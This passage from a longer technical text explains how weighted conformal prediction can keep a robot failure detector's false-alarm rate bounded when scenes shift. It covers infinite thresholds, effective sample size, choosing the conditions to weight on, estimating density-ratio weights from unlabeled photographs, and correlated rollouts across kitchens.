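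A designer might prefer to call a human whenever the threshold is infinite. This would raise an alarm on every rollout in such scenes, including the successful ones. In the tidy-and-cluttered example with 100 calibration rollouts, every success on a cluttered table would trigger a call, so the false-alarm rate would be at least 60%. The theorem still limits the remaining false alarms to 5% of all successful rollouts, which is up to 12.5% of those on tidy tables. Calling a human may be the right decision in a hospital or a kitchen, but the overall false-alarm rate is then no longer guaranteed to be at most 5%.

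Developers can avoid some infinite thresholds by changing the source scenes. If they put clutter on half of the source tables instead of a tenth, the weight of a cluttered table falls from 6 to 1.2, and about 23 calibration rollouts are enough for a finite threshold at α = 0.05.

Another option is to leave the new rollout's share out of the calculation. The calibration shares then add up to 1, and all new scenes get the same finite threshold, which is 9 in the nine-rollout example. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, calls this the natural object in practice because it needs no weight for the new case. This threshold is never higher than the full procedure's, so it can only add alarms.

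Leaving out the share at infinity loses the exact guarantee. A second paper by the same author, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), gives an example with ten equally weighted calibration scores and a 10% level. Without the share at infinity, the threshold is the ninth score, and a new score exceeds it with probability 2/11, or 18%. The paper proves that the versions with and without this share become practically interchangeable as the calibration set grows, if the weights do not vary too much. With the 10 to 50 successes of a typical robot study, the difference still matters.

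### Weights on a time-varying band

The same shares work for a time-varying band, such as the one Xu and colleagues use or the one in *SAFE* (2025), which also comes from successful rollouts. Xu and colleagues use group A of the calibration rollouts to fix the mean μ(t) and the scale s(t), and the deviations D of group B to set the width h.

Weighting changes only the choice of h, the band's width. The shares go to the D values of group B instead of the peaks, and the new rollout's share is placed at infinity, as before. With the D values sorted from smallest to largest, h is the first one at which the running sum of shares reaches 1 − α. A different weight in a new scene can make the band wider or narrower, but doesn't change its shape.

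The proof carries over because, given group A, D is a fixed function of a rollout, and the proof works for any such function. *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021), the source of the band that Xu and colleagues use, notes that conformal bands are valid for any scale s(t), and that the scale is chosen to make the band narrower. Developers can therefore leave group A unweighted without losing the guarantee. As long as they fix the weights before looking at group B, they could also weight group A's average towards conditions common in the new scenes, which might give a band that fits successful rollouts there more closely.

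Splitting the rollouts makes infinite thresholds more common, because only the weights in group B count towards the limit. Xu and colleagues had 12 to 23 successes for setting the band's width. At α = 0.05, 12 successes would give a finite band only in new scenes with a weight of at most 0.63 times the group's average, and 23 would raise that limit to 1.21 times.

### How much the calibration set is still worth

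Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative, because a few rollouts carry most of the total. Tibshirani and colleagues measure the loss by the effective sample size,

(w(X_1) + … + w(X_N))² / (w(X_1)² + … + w(X_N)²),

which is the number of equally weighted rollouts that would fix the threshold about as precisely. In the nine-rollout example it is 9² / (6 × 0.25 + 3 × 4) = 81/13.5 = 6. With equal weights it is N, and if one rollout outweighs all the others, it is close to 1.

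The realized false-alarm rate varies from one calibration set to the next even without weights, but Pournaderi notes that weights can widen this spread. Aiming for a level stricter than α can keep the realized rate within α for, say, 95% of calibration sets. For α = 0.05 and weights of up to 4, the stricter threshold is finite only with at least 9,600 calibration rollouts under one of the bounds in that paper, or 1,100 under a sharper one.

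A few large weights don't necessarily reduce precision much. In Pournaderi's running example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the calibration population to 1% of the new one. Its weight is 21, but 100 calibration points have an average effective sample size of about 83. The condition for a finite threshold is stricter. At α = 0.05, the detector would need about 400 calibration rollouts before it could raise an alarm in that subgroup.

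The effective sample size can also overstate the precision, because it ignores the scores. Pournaderi derives the exact variance of the realized rate for large calibration sets. This variance is proportional to the average, over the new population, of each case's weight times a squared factor. The factor is α for cases below the threshold and 1 − α for cases above it, so at α = 0.05 its square is 361 times larger for cases above the threshold. The precision therefore depends mostly on the weights of the few successful rollouts with very high scores.

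In the tidy-and-cluttered example, the high-scoring rollouts all come from cluttered tables, which have the large weight. The effective sample size of 100 calibration rollouts is about 26, but the variance formula gives only 17. The two figures would agree if high scores were equally common on both kinds of table. A robot that moves less smoothly in conditions that are more common in the new scenes is closer to the example than to this equal case.

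### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils, or wing sections. The covariate X had five numbers, including the sound's frequency and the airfoil's angle. The task was to predict an interval that contains the true noise level 90% of the time.

In each of 5,000 trials, they randomly split the data, using a quarter to fit a linear regression, another quarter (about 375 measurements) for calibration, and the other half for testing. To create a shift, they drew a second test set from the first, picking measurements with low frequency and high displacement thickness (a property of the airflow over the wing) more often. They knew the true weights because they had chosen the sampling probabilities. They also estimated weights from the covariates alone, using two kinds of classifier trained to distinguish calibration data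 from shifted test data.

| Test data | Weights | Coverage (target 90%) | Misses, the counterpart of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | None | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% | 17.8% |
| Shifted | True | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| Shifted | Estimated, logistic regression | 91.0% | 9.0% |
| Shifted | Estimated, random forest | 91.0% | 9.0% |

The shift nearly doubled the error rate, and weighting brought it back below 10%. Coverage still varied more between trials with the weighted method than with the unweighted method on unshifted data. To find out why, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only as many calibration points as each trial's effective sample size. Coverage then varied almost exactly as much as it had with weighting, so the smaller effective sample size explains the extra variation in this dataset.

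The weights restored coverage but did not improve the predictions. With the true weights, the intervals were longer than unweighted ones at the same effective sample size, because the regression was trained on unshifted data and fitted the shifted cases less well. Similarly, if a robot's failure score is trained only in source scenes, weighting can prevent too many false alarms, but the detector may miss more failures at the higher threshold.

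The researchers also applied estimated weights to data with no shift. Weights estimated by logistic regression gave nearly the same results as no weights, and those estimated by random forests made coverage and interval length slightly more variable. Unnecessary weighting therefore did little harm in this test.

The experiment was an easy case for the method. The shifted test set was a resample of the original one, so the relation between covariates and noise could not change and overlap was almost certain. Lee and Har set their thresholds with at most 50 successes per group of tasks, and the calibration set here was seven times larger than that. X was a list of five numbers, whereas a robot would have a camera image.

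## Choosing which conditions to weight on

In the airfoil experiment, the dataset supplied X as five numbers, and Tibshirani and colleagues constructed the shift so that only the distribution of X changed. Robot developers have to choose X themselves. It could be a few labels for the scene, the first camera image, each state and movement of the robot, or the recording of the whole rollout. This choice determines whether the false-alarm bound holds and how many calibration rollouts keep meaningful weight.

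### What has to stay the same

The bound requires that, for a given X, the peak scores of successful rollouts have the same distribution in the source scenes and the new ones. If developers compute the weights from the scenes alone, without knowing where the robot will succeed, the chance of success given X must also be the same in both. Here, "invariance" means both requirements together.

Invariance can fail even if the robot, the policy and the score stay the same. Suppose X records only whether a table is cluttered. The clutter is mostly books in the source scenes and mostly glassware in the new scenes, and reflections from the glassware raise the failure score. The weight for "cluttered" is still correct, but cluttered tables in the new scenes produce higher peak scores than those in the calibration rollouts. Any X leaves out some conditions that influence a rollout, but invariance still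 holds if those conditions don't affect scores or success, or if they are equally common in the source and new scenes among rollouts with the same X.

Adding conditions to X makes invariance more plausible because X leaves out less, but it can reduce overlap. When developers merge several values of X into one, the merged value's weight is the average of the separate weights over the source scenes, which makes the weights more even. Splitting a value does the reverse. With a large calibration set, adding a condition to X can therefore lower the effective sample size but not raise it.

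The effective sample size falls quickly as conditions are added. Suppose X consists of independent yes/no conditions, each present in half of the source scenes and 70% of the new ones. Each condition multiplies the weight by 1.4 if it is present and by 0.6 if it is absent. With 100 calibration rollouts, the effective sample size is about 86 for one condition, 64 for three, 23 for ten and roughly 1 for thirty. Infinite thresholds appear with even fewer conditions. With 50 calibration rollouts and α = 0.05, the threshold is infinite for any new scene whose weight exceeds 2.63. If X has three conditions, a scene with all of them has a weight of 1.4³ = 2.74. About a third of new scenes (0.7³) have all three, and the detector could not raise an alarm in any of them.

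A condition belongs in X only if its frequency has changed and it affects scores or success. Which conditions affect the scores depends on the detector. For example, towel color has to be in X with a novelty score, but developers could leave it out with a score that ignores color, if color doesn't affect the policy's success either.

### Four candidates for X

| Choice of X | When it is known | What can still differ given X | Overlap |
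|---|---|---|---|
| A few scene descriptors | Before the robot moves | Everything that is not on the list | Best |
| First camera image | Before the robot moves | Whatever the camera cannot see, and later events | Poor if every scene looks different |
| Each state-action pair | At each step | Physical properties missing from the state | Depends on the states that the robot reaches |
| Whole rollout | After the rollout ends | Nothing that affects the score | Worst |

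**Scene descriptors.** A descriptor is a label such as "dim light", "cluttered" or "metal cup". In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) list clutter, distractor objects, lighting, unfamiliar objects, altered starting positions and reworded instructions as changes that can make a vision-language-action policy fail. Their list is a reasonable starting point for X. They alter some of these conditions on purpose, run the policy again and add the new rollouts to the detector's training and calibration data, but they don't use weights.

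In simulation, they chose distractor objects that the instruction never mentions and that don't obstruct the original movement. They still do not assume that the new rollouts are exchangeable with the old ones, because the policy may move differently and its internal states may differ. Conditioning on a label for the task and target object is therefore not enough to make the score distribution the same in old and new scenes. When they added altered rollouts only to the calibration set, without retraining the score, the ROC-AUC for one simulated policy rose from 0.59 to 0.68. Unlike the usual ROC-AUC, this one can change with calibration because they computed it from thresholds at nine nominal levels. The increase shows that the mix of conditions in the calibration set affects detection, but it does not show whether the false-alarm rate stayed within its nominal level.

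Weighting on a short list of conditions has a statistical advantage. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves much tighter bounds on the harm from inaccurate weights than the general theory gives when the weights depend only on a rollout's group.

Tibshirani and colleagues give an example in which weighting on one variable is enough. Ancestry influences genes, and genes influence life expectancy. If a new population differs only in its mix of ancestries, and people of the same ancestry have the same distribution of genes as before, the likelihood ratio for ancestry and genes together reduces to the ratio for ancestry alone. For a robot, scene descriptors such as "cluttered and dim" take the place of ancestry, and the camera image takes the place of genes. Weighting on the descriptors is then as good as weighting on the image, and far easier, as long as images with the same descriptors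 have the same distribution in the source and new scenes. This assumption is strong if the source scenes are three rooms in one laboratory.

The first camera image captures conditions that nobody thought to list. The policy also acts on it, so two rollouts with the same first image, instruction and joint positions begin with the same distribution of movements. That makes invariance more plausible than with a handful of labels, though the image can't show the weight of a pot, the twist of a rope or a person who walks in halfway through. Overlap is difficult to achieve because no two kitchens produce the same image.

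X can be a state-action pair, where the state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment and the action is the movement that the policy then chooses. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) use such pairs to calibrate a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see next. Their X is two recent frames and a movement described by seven numbers, and their score is the prediction error. The next frame depends on physics, which is the same in every kitchen, so invariance is plausible if the two recent frames show everything else that affects the next one.

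They tested weights on 192 such steps from 15 recorded episodes in which a real robot arm picked, pushed and folded things. To create a shift, they drew calibration data mainly from small movements and test data mainly from large ones, which the model predicted less well. At the strongest shift, prediction sets meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered 55.0% without weights and 91.0% with the true weights, and the effective sample size dropped from 500 to 73. Invariance could not fail in this test because both sets came from the same 192 steps. The weights depended only on the size of the movement, so the test is closer to weighting on a single descriptor than on images.

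Such a guarantee covers one step at a time, and Mittal and Gupta say that covering a whole trajectory needs more data or other methods. An average LIBERO-Long rollout has 253 steps, so dividing a 5% false-alarm rate evenly among them allows about 0.02% per step. At that rate, a finite threshold requires at least 5,059 calibration rollouts, even with equal weights.

If X is the recording of the **whole rollout**, the score is invariant by construction, because the detector computes it from the recording. Two identical recordings have identical peaks wherever they were made. The earlier proof then applies if overlap holds, with the ratio of the two distributions of recordings as the weight. Overlap is a problem because a recording contains the descriptors, the first image and every state and action, so it can't have more overlap than any of them. The weight is also unknown until the rollout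 ends, when an alarm is no longer useful.

### Weights for successful rollouts from unlabeled scenes

In the earlier example of plain and cluttered tables, the weights computed from all scenes differed from the weights for successes only by a factor of 1.25, and the reason applies beyond that example.

Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of condition x among all attempts in the source scenes and in the new scenes. Let a(x) be the chance of success given x, which invariance makes the same in both, and let A_p and A_q be the overall success rates. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of x among successes are

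p(x | success) = a(x) · p(x) / A_p and q(x | success) = a(x) · q(x) / A_q.

Dividing the second by the first cancels a(x):

q(x | success) / p(x | success) = (A_p / A_q) · w(x).

The factor A_p / A_q is the same for every rollout, so it cancels from the shares. In the example, the success rates were 75% and 60%, so the factor is 0.75/0.60 = 1.25.

Since A_q drops out of the calculation, developers who fix X before the attempt starts only need to know which conditions occur in the new scenes. They can set up the robot's camera in 200 new kitchens and photograph the worktops without attempting the task. In the source scenes, they should keep the first images of both failed and successful attempts.

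The derivation also works if the robot's success rate drops by the same factor for every x in the new scenes, because that factor joins the constant and cancels. If the drop varies with x, the factor doesn't cancel. For example, if the success rate drops from 45% to 30% on cluttered tables but stays at 90% on plain ones, a cluttered calibration rollout should count 2.7 times as much as a plain one, but the weights from the scenes alone still make it count four times as much.

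Ann-Kristin Malz and her co-authors face the same problem in *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction*. They calibrate separately on signals and on noise, but don't know which of the new observations are signals. One of their approximations compares all new observations with all calibration observations, which under invariance gives the right weights up to a constant. Another, which they call semi-conditional, compares all new observations with the calibration observations of one class. The robot equivalent compares all new attempts with the calibration successes:

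q(x) / p(x | success) = w(x) · A_p / a(x).

The extra a(x) in the denominator inflates the weight of conditions in which the robot rarely succeeds. This is why cluttered tables counted eight times as much as plain ones in the earlier example, instead of four times. With success rates of 45% and 90%, the distortion is only a factor of two, but it can be much larger if X includes events during the rollout, because a(x) can then fall almost to zero.

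### Features recorded during the rollout

Adding such events to X can look attractive because a detector receives a stream of images, and the first one may reveal little about how hard the task will be. Suppose that X records whether the robot has dropped an object. The robot drops one in 1% of its successful rollouts and 90% of its failed ones, and it succeeds half the time. Suppose also that the new scenes are exactly like the source scenes, so every weight should be 1.

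The developers train a domain classifier, a model that tells source data from new data, on the calibration successes and all the new rollouts. Drops occur in 1% of the successes and 45.5% of the new rollouts, so a perfect classifier gives rollouts with a drop a weight of 45.5 and those without one a weight of 0.55. The scenes are the same in both sets, so the classifier has learned to recognize failure.

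When the robot then drops something, the detector recomputes its threshold with a weight of 45.5 for the current rollout. If none of the 50 calibration successes included a drop, their weights add up to 27.5, and the current rollout's share is 45.5/73, or 62%. At α = 0.05, this makes the threshold infinite, so the detector cannot raise an alarm after the drop, when it should. A finite threshold would require about 865 calibration successes, compared with 19 without weights. The false-alarm rate stays low, so a test that measures only false alarms would not reveal the problem.

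In weighted conformal prediction, a new observation's p-value is the weighted share of observations that score at least as high, counting the new one, and an alarm requires it to be at most α. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that this p-value can never be smaller than the new observation's own share of the weights, however extreme its score is. The paper gets its weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration data, all of it normal, from a whole batch of new data, and the classifier takes the observation itself as input. If the batch contains anomalies, the classifier can learn to recognize them and give them large weights, which can prevent an alarm. The paper also clips the most extreme 5% of the weights at each end, which limits the damage if anomalies are rare, but many robot policies fail in half of their rollouts.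 *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) defines the weights by comparing normal calibration data with normal new data, which leaves the anomalies out.

A standard way to avoid the floor is to multiply the new observation's share by a random number between 0 and 1. This keeps the guarantee, but Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that an unlucky draw can hide a real anomaly. In the example, the p-value of a dropped object would be a random number between 0 and 0.62, so even an extreme score would set off an alarm only 8% of the time. Their alternative smooths the scores into a continuous distribution, which removes the floor but gives up the finite-sample guarantee.

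Including failed source rollouts in the classifier's training data would fix the example, because drops would then be equally common in the source and new rollouts, but it would not fix the general case. If drops rise from 10% of all source rollouts to 40% of all new ones, a rollout with a drop has a weight of 4. The limit for 50 calibration successes without a drop is about 1.75, so the threshold again becomes infinite when the robot drops something. This approach also requires running the robot in the new scenes, which the weights were supposed to avoid.

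Malz and her co-authors also try using their signal classifier to guess the missing labels. A robot developer could likewise keep only the new rollouts with low failure scores and assume they succeeded. That would discard the successes with high scores, which determine the threshold.

It is safer to weight only on conditions X that are known before the robot moves. Mittal and Gupta's method likewise allows only variables that are known before the predicted outcome. They predict the next camera frame, so the current state qualifies. For a failure detector, the outcome is the whole rollout. A state from halfway through the rollout does not qualify because it already shows whether the robot is failing.

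### A changed scene and a changed policy

Robots often get a new policy and a new scene in the same month, and the two changes call for different weights. Mittal and Gupta separate them by writing the probability of a step as a product: how often the robot is in state s, times the probability that the policy chooses action a there, times the probability of what follows. Physics fixes the last factor, so it cancels from the ratio between the new conditions (t) and the old ones (b):

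w(s, a) = [d_t(s) / d_b(s)] · [π_t(a | s) / π_b(a | s)].

The first term compares how often the robot visits each state (the state occupancy), and the second compares the policies' choices. If the scene changes but the policy stays the same, the second term is 1 and only the occupancy needs correcting. If the policy changes but the robot starts from the same states, the first term is 1 for the first step. After that, the new policy takes the robot into different states, so the first term is no longer 1.

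The same reasoning applies to a whole rollout. Its probability is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probabilities of the policy's choice and the physical result at every step. If only the scene changes, the later factors cancel in the likelihood ratio, so the whole rollout has the same weight as its starting state. Developers can then use the starting state, which is known before the robot moves, as X and keep the invariance built into the whole rollout. This requires that the starting state include everything relevant, even what the camera can't see, and that nothing from outside intervene later. A first image meets these requirements only approximately.

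When the policy changes but the scenes don't, the starting states cancel out of the weights. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) covers this case, where both policies have the same distribution of starting states and differ only in what happens afterward. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes the simplest version, a single decision, as a shift in the distribution of the outcome given X while the distribution of X stays the same. If a failure detector used the first image as X, every weight would be 1, and the weighted threshold would be the same as the ordinary one. Retraining the policy therefore requires either new calibration rollouts or weights based on the actions.

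One advantage of weighting on actions is that developers can compute the weights exactly. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe policy to limit the risk of a new one, and they note that an agent's action distribution under each of its policies is known exactly. Their argument assumes that the environment does not change. No one has a formula for the distribution of kitchens, so developers have to estimate the scene term from data.

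The disadvantage is that the ratios multiply over the rollout. If weighting by the ratio at one step preserved 99% of the effective sample size, and the steps were independent, weighting by the ratios at 253 steps would preserve about 8%. Fifty calibration rollouts would then have an effective sample size of about four.

### Many new scenes, not one kitchen

The weighted guarantee is an average over the new scenes, so it suits a company that installs robots in hundreds of kitchens and counts false alarms across all of them. Suppose the robot succeeds equally often in every kitchen, but successful rollouts always set off an alarm in one of every 20 kitchens and never do in the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%, which meets a 5% guarantee, but the detector is useless in the kitchens where it always sounds.

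Weighting on more detail still guarantees coverage only on average, not in each kitchen. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method with guaranteed coverage at every single value of a continuous X, whatever the data distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length, which for a detector means infinite thresholds. Descriptors with only a few values avoid this result, since developers can calibrate separately on dim, cluttered scenes, for example, if they have enough successes there. But the guarantee would still be an average over dim, cluttered kitchens. Conditions missing from X, such as a glossy worktop, may average out over hundreds of kitchens, but they persist in a single kitchen.

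The theorem also assumes that calibration rollouts are independent, but rollouts in the same kitchen share lamps, a worktop and a camera angle. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that data from real deployments tend to be correlated over time and therefore not exchangeable.

The false alarm rate in a new scene can be well above α. Suppose developers record 20 successful rollouts in each of five kitchens, and the kitchen alone determines the peak score. With 100 rollouts and α = 0.05, the standard threshold is the fifth-largest peak, which belongs to the highest-scoring kitchen. A sixth kitchen is as likely as any of the others to score highest, so there is a 1/6 (17%) chance that every successful rollout there sets off a false alarm. Recording 1,000 rollouts in the same five kitchens would not lower this chance. Real scores also vary within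 a kitchen, so the true false alarm rate would normally lie between 5% and 17%.

Statisticians call data with several measurements per subject hierarchical. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) distinguishes predictions for a new subject from predictions for one already in the data. A measurement of a new subject is not exchangeable with the full dataset. For a subject already in the data, a prediction set built from that subject's measurements alone is valid. Likewise, a robot that stays in one of its calibration kitchens can use a threshold from that kitchen's rollouts, without weights.

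For new kitchens, the simplest valid design is to attempt the task once per kitchen and add the rollout to the calibration set if it succeeds. These rollouts are independent, so the weighted theorem applies directly. At a success rate of one half, collecting 19 successes takes about 38 kitchens. Picking one success from several attempts in each kitchen would be a slightly different design, because a kitchen where the robot rarely succeeds would count as much as one where it nearly always does, while the success-only weights assume that kitchens count in proportion to their success rates.

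Without weights, developers can use all the rollouts from K kitchens by giving each kitchen a total share of 1/(K + 1), divided among its rollouts, and placing the remaining 1/(K + 1) at infinity. The threshold is finite only if 1/(K + 1) is at most α, so a 5% level again requires at least 19 kitchens. Four kitchens can support 20% at best, and a single laboratory bench can support 50%, however many rollouts it supplies. With weights, the earlier limits on N for finite thresholds must also count kitchens. The example in which cluttered tables became six times as common needed about 114 calibration rollouts, and therefore about 114 kitchens. Mittal and Gupta resampled whole episodes to compute some of their uncertainty intervals, but by the same count, their 15 episodes could not support a level below 1/16, or 6.25%, for a sixteenth episode.

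Repeated rollouts in one kitchen help even out the false alarm rate between kitchens, but a low nominal level for new kitchens depends on the number of kitchens. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) points out that a study designer can often choose between many groups with few measurements and few groups with many. For repeated measurements at the same X, it proposes a method that controls the second moment of the error rate, so that a few kitchens with constant false alarms count more heavily than they do in a plain average.

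Developers may also have a few successful rollouts from the new kitchen, though fewer than the 19 that separate calibration requires. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines a reference set of earlier groups with some initial observations from the new one. Its guarantee still holds only on average over new groups.

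## Estimating the weights from unlabeled data in new scenes

The examples so far used known proportions, but in practice developers have to estimate the weights from unlabeled data. If X is a short list of descriptors, they can count how often each condition occurs in the source scenes and in the new ones. Counting fails for camera images, so developers usually use a domain classifier and convert its output probabilities into weights.

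### From photographs to weights

1. In each new scene, put the robot's camera in its starting position and take a photograph. Do the same in the source scenes, including those where the robot failed.
2. Turn each photograph into features. These can be a few descriptors, or an embedding, the list of several hundred numbers that a pretrained image network computes from a picture.
3. Split the source scenes into two groups without looking at how the attempts there ended. The first group is for training the classifier and the second for setting the threshold.
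4. Train the classifier on the first group and the new photographs. Its output h(x) estimates the probability that photograph x comes from a new scene.
5. Convert h(x) into a weight with the formula below.
6. Check the probabilities on photographs from scenes that the classifier has not seen.
7. Compute weights for the successful rollouts in the second group, which are the calibration rollouts, and for each new rollout. Then set the threshold from the running sum of shares, as before.

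In step 1, the source and new images must come from the same camera. If the source images come from the robot and the new ones from a phone, the classifier will learn to tell the two cameras apart.

The formula in step 5 follows from Bayes' rule. Let ρ (rho) be the share of the classifier's training photographs that come from new scenes. This share is the class prior. With p(x) and q(x) as the probabilities of x in the source and new scenes, a perfect classifier outputs

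h(x) = ρ · q(x) / (ρ · q(x) + (1 − ρ) · p(x)).

The probability of the opposite case, 1 − h(x), has the same denominator, with (1 − ρ) · p(x) on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves ρ/(1 − ρ) times q(x)/p(x), so

w(x) = q(x)/p(x) = (1 − ρ)/ρ · h(x)/(1 − h(x)).

In the earlier example, a third of the source tables and two thirds of the new ones are cluttered. With 150 source and 300 new photographs, ρ is 2/3. Of the cluttered photographs, 50 are source and 200 are new, so h is 0.8 and the odds h/(1 − h) are 4. Multiplying by (1 − ρ)/ρ = 0.5 gives the correct weight of 2. For plain tables, h is 0.5 and the weight is 0.5.

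Tibshirani and colleagues leave out the factor (1 − ρ)/ρ because it cancels from the shares. But it matters for any rule that depends on a weight's absolute size, such as a cap. Many software packages can give both classes equal influence during training, which makes ρ equal to 1/2 regardless of the counts.

### Checking the classifier's probabilities

Small errors in h become large errors in the weight when h is close to 1. With equal numbers of photographs from the old and new scenes, h = 0.90 gives a weight of 9, h = 0.95 gives 19 and h = 0.99 gives 99. Developers can test for overconfidence by grouping the held-out photographs by h and comparing each group's average h with the share that came from new scenes. If only 80% of the photographs with h = 0.95 came from new scenes, their weight should be 4 instead of 19. A second logistic regression, with the log-odds of h as its only input,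 can correct such errors.

A classifier can pass this test without being informative. One that always outputs ρ passes it perfectly and gives every rollout a weight of 1. In general, a classifier that passes gives the correct likelihood ratio for its own output h, as if it had grouped the photographs by h and weighted each group. Invariance then has to hold for rollouts with the same h, and it can fail if lighting affects the scores but the features leave it out.

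An experiment in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) shows how hard such a failure is to notice. It used photographs of clothing, with the test set shifted towards items that an image classifier was unsure about. The thresholds were meant to keep the error rate at or below 10% in 95% of trials. When the domain classifier was given only the image classifier's ten class probabilities, the error rate exceeded 10% in 28.0% of the 400 trials. When it was also given three summary measures of uncertainty, that share fell to 6.5%, about the same as with the true weights (7.0%). The poorer features had made the weights too even, and the effective sample size, which stayed near 80% of the calibration set, gave no sign of this.

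Two other checks use the fact that correct weights turn source averages into new-scene averages. Over held-out source photographs, the weights should average about 1, and the weighted average of any feature should match its average in the new scenes. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025), which deals with missing data, uses a second classifier for the other check. For a robot, developers would draw source photographs with probabilities proportional to their weights, mix them with an equal number of new photographs, and train a classifier to separate the two groups. If it separates them easily, the weights are poor. If it does no better than chance, it has found no error in the weights, but it can miss the same lighting change as the first classifier if both use the same features.

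### Fitting the ratio without a classifier

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) lists kernel mean matching, KLIEP and least-squares fitting as popular methods for estimating the ratio directly. In the formulas below, x_1 to x_n are the source photographs and x′_1 to x′_m are the new ones.

**Kernel mean matching** picks one weight for each source photograph so that the weighted source photographs have the same average features as the new ones. It minimizes

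‖ (1/n) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ φ(x′_j) ‖²,

where φ(x) is a long list of features that a kernel, a function measuring how similar two photographs are, supplies implicitly. Constraints keep each weight between zero and a maximum and their average close to 1. The method returns a list of weights, not a function of x. To weight the calibration rollouts, developers would have to include them in the fit, and there would still be no weight for the new rollout, which the threshold needs.

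**KLIEP** (Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure) does return a function. It builds w(x) as a sum of smooth bumps centered on new photographs, with nonnegative heights, and chooses the heights that maximize

(1/m) Σ log w(x′_j), subject to (1/n) Σ w(x_i) = 1.

The objective is higher when the weights on new photographs are larger, and the constraint keeps the weights from growing everywhere at once. Maximizing the objective under this constraint is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the new scenes and the reweighted source scenes.

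**Least-squares importance fitting** minimizes the average squared difference between w and the true ratio w\* over the source scenes. The true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square gives

½ E_source[(w − w\*)²] = ½ E_source[w²] − E_new[w] + a constant,

because multiplying by w\* turns a source average into a new-scene average. Photographs can supply both remaining averages. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, writes w(x) as a sum of features φ_l(x) with coefficients θ_l and adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients. As *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes, this is a quadratic problem with a closed-form solution, which here is

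θ = (H + λI)⁻¹ b.

H contains the average product of each pair of features over the source photographs, b contains the average of each feature over the new photographs, and I is the identity matrix. If the two features are "plain" and "cluttered", H has 2/3 and 1/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is (1/3, 2/3). Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 2. KLIEP, kernel mean matching, and a classifier give the same weights. The methods differ only when they have to generalize to photographs unlike those they were fitted to.

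Nobody appears to have compared these methods on robot data, so the recommendations in this table are judgments based on how much each method has to estimate.

| Method | Tens of independent scenes per side | Hundreds per side |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | One to three descriptors | More descriptors, if each combination still occurs often |
| Logistic regression | A few features, with a penalty | Ten or twenty features taken from an embedding |
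| Kernel mean matching | A few features, as a check on other weights | The same, with more features |
| KLIEP | Risky, because the bumps rest on few photographs | A few features whose effect on the weight is not a simple curve |
| uLSIF | A few features and a strong penalty | Like KLIEP, but quicker to refit with each scene left out in turn |

The available evidence favors simple models. Logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the ratio is a weighted sum of the features. In a test with five covariates, Pournaderi found that logistic regression kept the error in the weights small, while a kernel estimate did not, mainly because it inflated the largest weight. In Mittal and Gupta's robot-arm experiment, logistic regression on one feature, the size of the movement, estimated slopes of 1, 2 and 3 as 1.007, 2.001 and 3.005 on average. In both tests, the true ratio had exactly the form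 that logistic regression assumes, which can't be relied on with photographs of kitchens.

### Counting scenes instead of frames

Twenty rollouts of 250 frames each contain 5,000 images, but frames from the same rollout are correlated, so they carry far less information than 5,000 independent images. Statisticians estimate that m correlated measurements carry about as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two. If r is 0.5, the 250 frames of a rollout carry about as much information as two independent frames, and the whole set as much as 40. Lou and Luo warn that the effective sample size overstates the information in data that are correlated in time or space, and their guarantees exclude such data.

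Dependence also makes the check on held-out photographs unreliable. If developers assign frames to the training and test sets at random, both contain frames from the same kitchens. The classifier can then score well on the test set by recognizing a kitchen's tiles, so a high score doesn't show that it will work in a new kitchen. Developers should instead assign each scene entirely to one set. *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (2026) similarly puts all of a subject's measurements into the same subset, then estimates the ratio on one subset and the regression on the other.

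The number of source scenes can limit the accuracy of the weights more than the number of new ones. Suppose that clutter is on 10% of source tables and 60% of new ones, so its weight is their ratio, 6, and that developers estimate both shares by counting 100 source scenes and 20 new ones. The estimated weight then has a standard error of about 35% of its size. Photographing 200 new scenes instead of 20 lowers this only to 31%, because the source share is still estimated from about 10 cluttered tables. Photographing 1,000 source scenes and 20 new ones lowers it to 21%. Similarly, in Wang and Goel's theoretical guarantee for ratios of up to B, the number of unlabeled source examples grows with the fourth power of B, while the number of new ones grows with its square.

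### What the unlabeled data cost

Photographing a worktop takes only a camera and a minute or two, so it is easy to photograph extra source scenes without running the robot. Using these photographs to train the classifier avoids giving up calibration rollouts, but the extra scenes must have the same mix of conditions as the calibration scenes. Pournaderi points out that the weights are automatically independent of the calibration data if the source side of the ratio comes from the training data. For a robot, that would mean using the first images of the demonstrations that trained the policy. If people recorded these mostly at tidy tables and the calibration rollouts include more clutter, the weights would be calculated relative to the wrong mix of scenes.

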